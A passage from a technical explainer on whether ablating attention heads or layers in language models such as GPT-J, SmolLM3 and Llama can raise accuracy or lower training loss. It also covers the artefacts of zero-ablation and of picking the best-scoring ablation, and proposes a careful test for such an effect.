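| Checking claims (FEVER) | 50.2% | 56.2% | 1.24 | 1.27 |
| Multi-step questions (HotPotQA) | 19.6% | 19.5% | 3.40 | 3.39 |

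In three of the five tests, accuracy rose while the loss on the same questions got worse. Accuracy depends only on which answer the model ranks highest, whereas the loss depends on how much probability the model gives the right answer. An ablation can therefore correct many answers that were wrong by a small margin and still make the model's probabilities worse.

The loss on CounterFact also improved, so the choice of metric can't explain that gain. Most of the facts GPT-J recovered appear rarely in its training data. Before the ablation, it had often answered those questions with common words such as "the" or "of". Sharma and colleagues suggest that the weaker patterns encode several conflicting answers, which combine into a generic one. *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning* (2024) attributes the generic words to feed-forward layers, which learn what words commonly follow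 others. Trimming these layers lets the model give the answer from the context instead. Generic words are a good guess in most text, so patterns that favour them can lower the average loss while making answers about rare facts worse.

Sharma and colleagues checked this trade-off on the Pile, GPT-J's own training data. Perplexity rose from 4.8 to 5.0 when they trimmed the input matrix of a feed-forward layer and to 4.9 when they trimmed the output matrix, which correspond to increases in loss of about 0.04 and 0.02. They add that adjusting the model's overall confidence might undo these increases.

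### Newer language models

Nguyen and colleagues also searched for harmful heads in three language models with 3 billion parameters each. They zeroed every head separately, took the ten whose removal helped most, and tried all combinations of up to three. They then tested the best combination on examples that had played no role in the search. Accuracy rose in all twelve cases:

| Test | SmolLM3 | Qwen2.5 | Llama 3.2 |
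|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 70.4% → 83.5% | 89.5% → 90.9% | 68.0% → 74.3% |
| Yes/no questions (BoolQ) | 82.6% → 84.9% | 80.2% → 82.4% | 78.7% → 81.3% |
| Likely continuations (HellaSwag) | 75.8% → 77.1% | 75.0% → 76.7% | 71.6% → 73.8% |
| Programming (MBPP) | 50.4% → 52.0% | 60.4% → 62.2% | 47.8% → 53.0% |

Some of the gains are tiny, such as SmolLM3 solving eight more programming problems out of 500. But twelve gains out of twelve are unlikely to be luck, and SmolLM3 made 44% fewer arithmetic errors. Nguyen and colleagues don't claim that their toy model explains these results.

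Other recent papers also report gains from removing trained components. *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (2026) reports net gains on specific prediction tasks after zeroing a small set of attention heads in models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. Performance collapsed once about 100 to 400 heads were removed, depending on the model, the task and the kind of head. *TELL-TALE* (2025) removes whole layers chosen separately for each task, and finds improvements in five models with up to 8 billion parameters, including Llama 3.1 and Mistral. *Do All Individual Layers Help?* (2026) finds that bypassing a single "task-interfering" layer of a model for images and text can substantially improve performance on some tasks.

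Studies that remove parts without choosing them to suit a particular task mostly find that performance falls. In *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026), removing up to eight attention layers usually lowered accuracy by less than 6 percentage points. In *No Free Swap* (2026), removing a layer of GPT-2 Medium that is nearly interchangeable with others lowered average accuracy by 1.6%, with no loss on two of the tasks, while removing the first layer lowered it by 18%. Removing a part that burdened the whole network should improve performance on many tasks at once, and neither study reports such an improvement.

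Whether a layer seems dispensable can depend on what is measured. *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove* (2026) removes a quarter of a Llama model. Choosing layers by how well the remaining model predicted Wikipedia text gave 54.4% accuracy on WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning. Choosing them by task performance gave 67.6%. The middle layers that seemed dispensable for predicting text were important for the reasoning test.

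The recent experiments described here support the older claim that removing heads can raise a score, and the gains in newer models are often larger than those Michel and colleagues found. They also support the broader idea behind LASER, that a model with selected parts removed can outperform the full model. But the gains come mainly from choosing what to remove for a particular task, and none of the experiments measured whether the ablated model predicted its training data better.

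### Artefacts of ablation and selection

Zero-ablation can create an apparent gain by removing a part's average output. Suppose a head adds 1 to the logit of "yes" on every question, and the model answers "yes" too often on some test. Zeroing the head would raise accuracy even though the head contains no information about the questions, while replacing the head's output with its average would leave accuracy unchanged.

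Wang and colleagues found zero-ablation noisy and replaced activations with their averages instead. Halawi and colleagues zeroed attention heads but counted an answer as correct if its probability was above its own median over the dataset, which largely cancels a constant preference for one label. Nguyen and colleagues also zeroed heads, so a constant shift toward one answer could account for some of the gain on BoolQ, where every answer is yes or no.

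Testing many parts and reporting the best one also produces apparent gains. SmolLM3 has 576 heads. If none of them mattered and each ablation changed measured accuracy randomly, with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points, the best of the 576 would seem to improve accuracy by about 1.5 points. This gain would vanish on new examples. Nguyen et al. and Sharma et al. avoid this problem by testing on separate data.

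Training may also stop before it has finished correcting a part. In a smaller translation model, Michel and colleagues found that all heads mattered about equally in the first two epochs. From the tenth epoch on, removing up to 40% of them lowered the score by only 10% to 15%. An ablation result can therefore depend on when training ended. Halawi and colleagues doubt that too little training explains their findings, because stopping the computation after 19 layers also improved performance on all 14 datasets for Llama 2, which had a larger training budget relative to its size.

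Ablation can also hide the effect of the part removed. When Wang and colleagues removed the three main heads that copy the right name, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of this compensation to the two negative heads, which have less to suppress once the copying heads are gone. A harmful part could look harmless if the rest of the network compensates for its removal in the same way.

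### The decisive measurement

A real exception to the shared-loss argument would be a part whose removal lowers the training objective on the training data, by more than noise, late in training. The test would need several precautions:

- The data should be a large random sample of the training set, in its original proportions.
- The result should be the same whether researchers replace the part's output with zero or with its average.
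- Researchers should choose candidate parts on one sample and confirm them on another.
- The effect should persist at later points in the same training run.

The task loss needs to be checked separately from the full training objective. Removing any part reduces the weight-decay penalty, so removing a nearly unused neuron could slightly lower the objective even if the neuron was doing no harm.

Small effects can be measured. If an ablation changes the loss on individual tokens with a standard deviation of 0.1, averaging over a million independent tokens gives the mean change to within about 0.0001. Neighbouring tokens aren't independent, so a real test would need more tokens, but the effect of head 10.7 was around a hundred times that margin of error.

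For some parts, one can predict the outcome. Suppose a part adds its output directly to the logits. The usual loss for language models is a convex function of the logits, which means that its curve never falls below its tangents. If L(g) is the task loss when the part's gate is g, then

L(0) ≥ L(1) − L′(1).

When training with weight decay of strength λ has settled, the slope L′(1) equals −λ|w|², where w is the list of the part's outgoing weights. So

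L(0) ≥ L(1) + λ|w|².

If a part affects the output only directly, the task loss is convex in the gate that scales the part's contribution. Once training has minimized the loss over that gate, removing the part can't lower the loss on the training data. Most of the effect of head 10.7 on the loss is direct, apart from a rescaling step before the output, so the rise in loss that McDougall and colleagues measured when they removed it is expected. An exception would have to be a part that acts mainly through later layers, where the loss needn't be convex in the gate and a barrier of higher loss could keep training from removing the part.

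None of the studies described here reports a part that passes this test. In the two closest measurements, ablating head 10.7 raised the loss on a copy of GPT-2's training data, and LASER raised GPT-J's perplexity on the Pile. These results are evidence against such parts, but weak evidence about networks in general, because neither team searched for parts whose removal lowers the training loss. McDougall and colleagues examined a head already known to lower the right answer's score, and Sharma and colleagues selected their ablations for accuracy on factual questions. Researchers could run such a search on GPT-J, whose training data are public, by ablating each head and feed-forward layer in turn and ranking them by the change in loss on the Pile.
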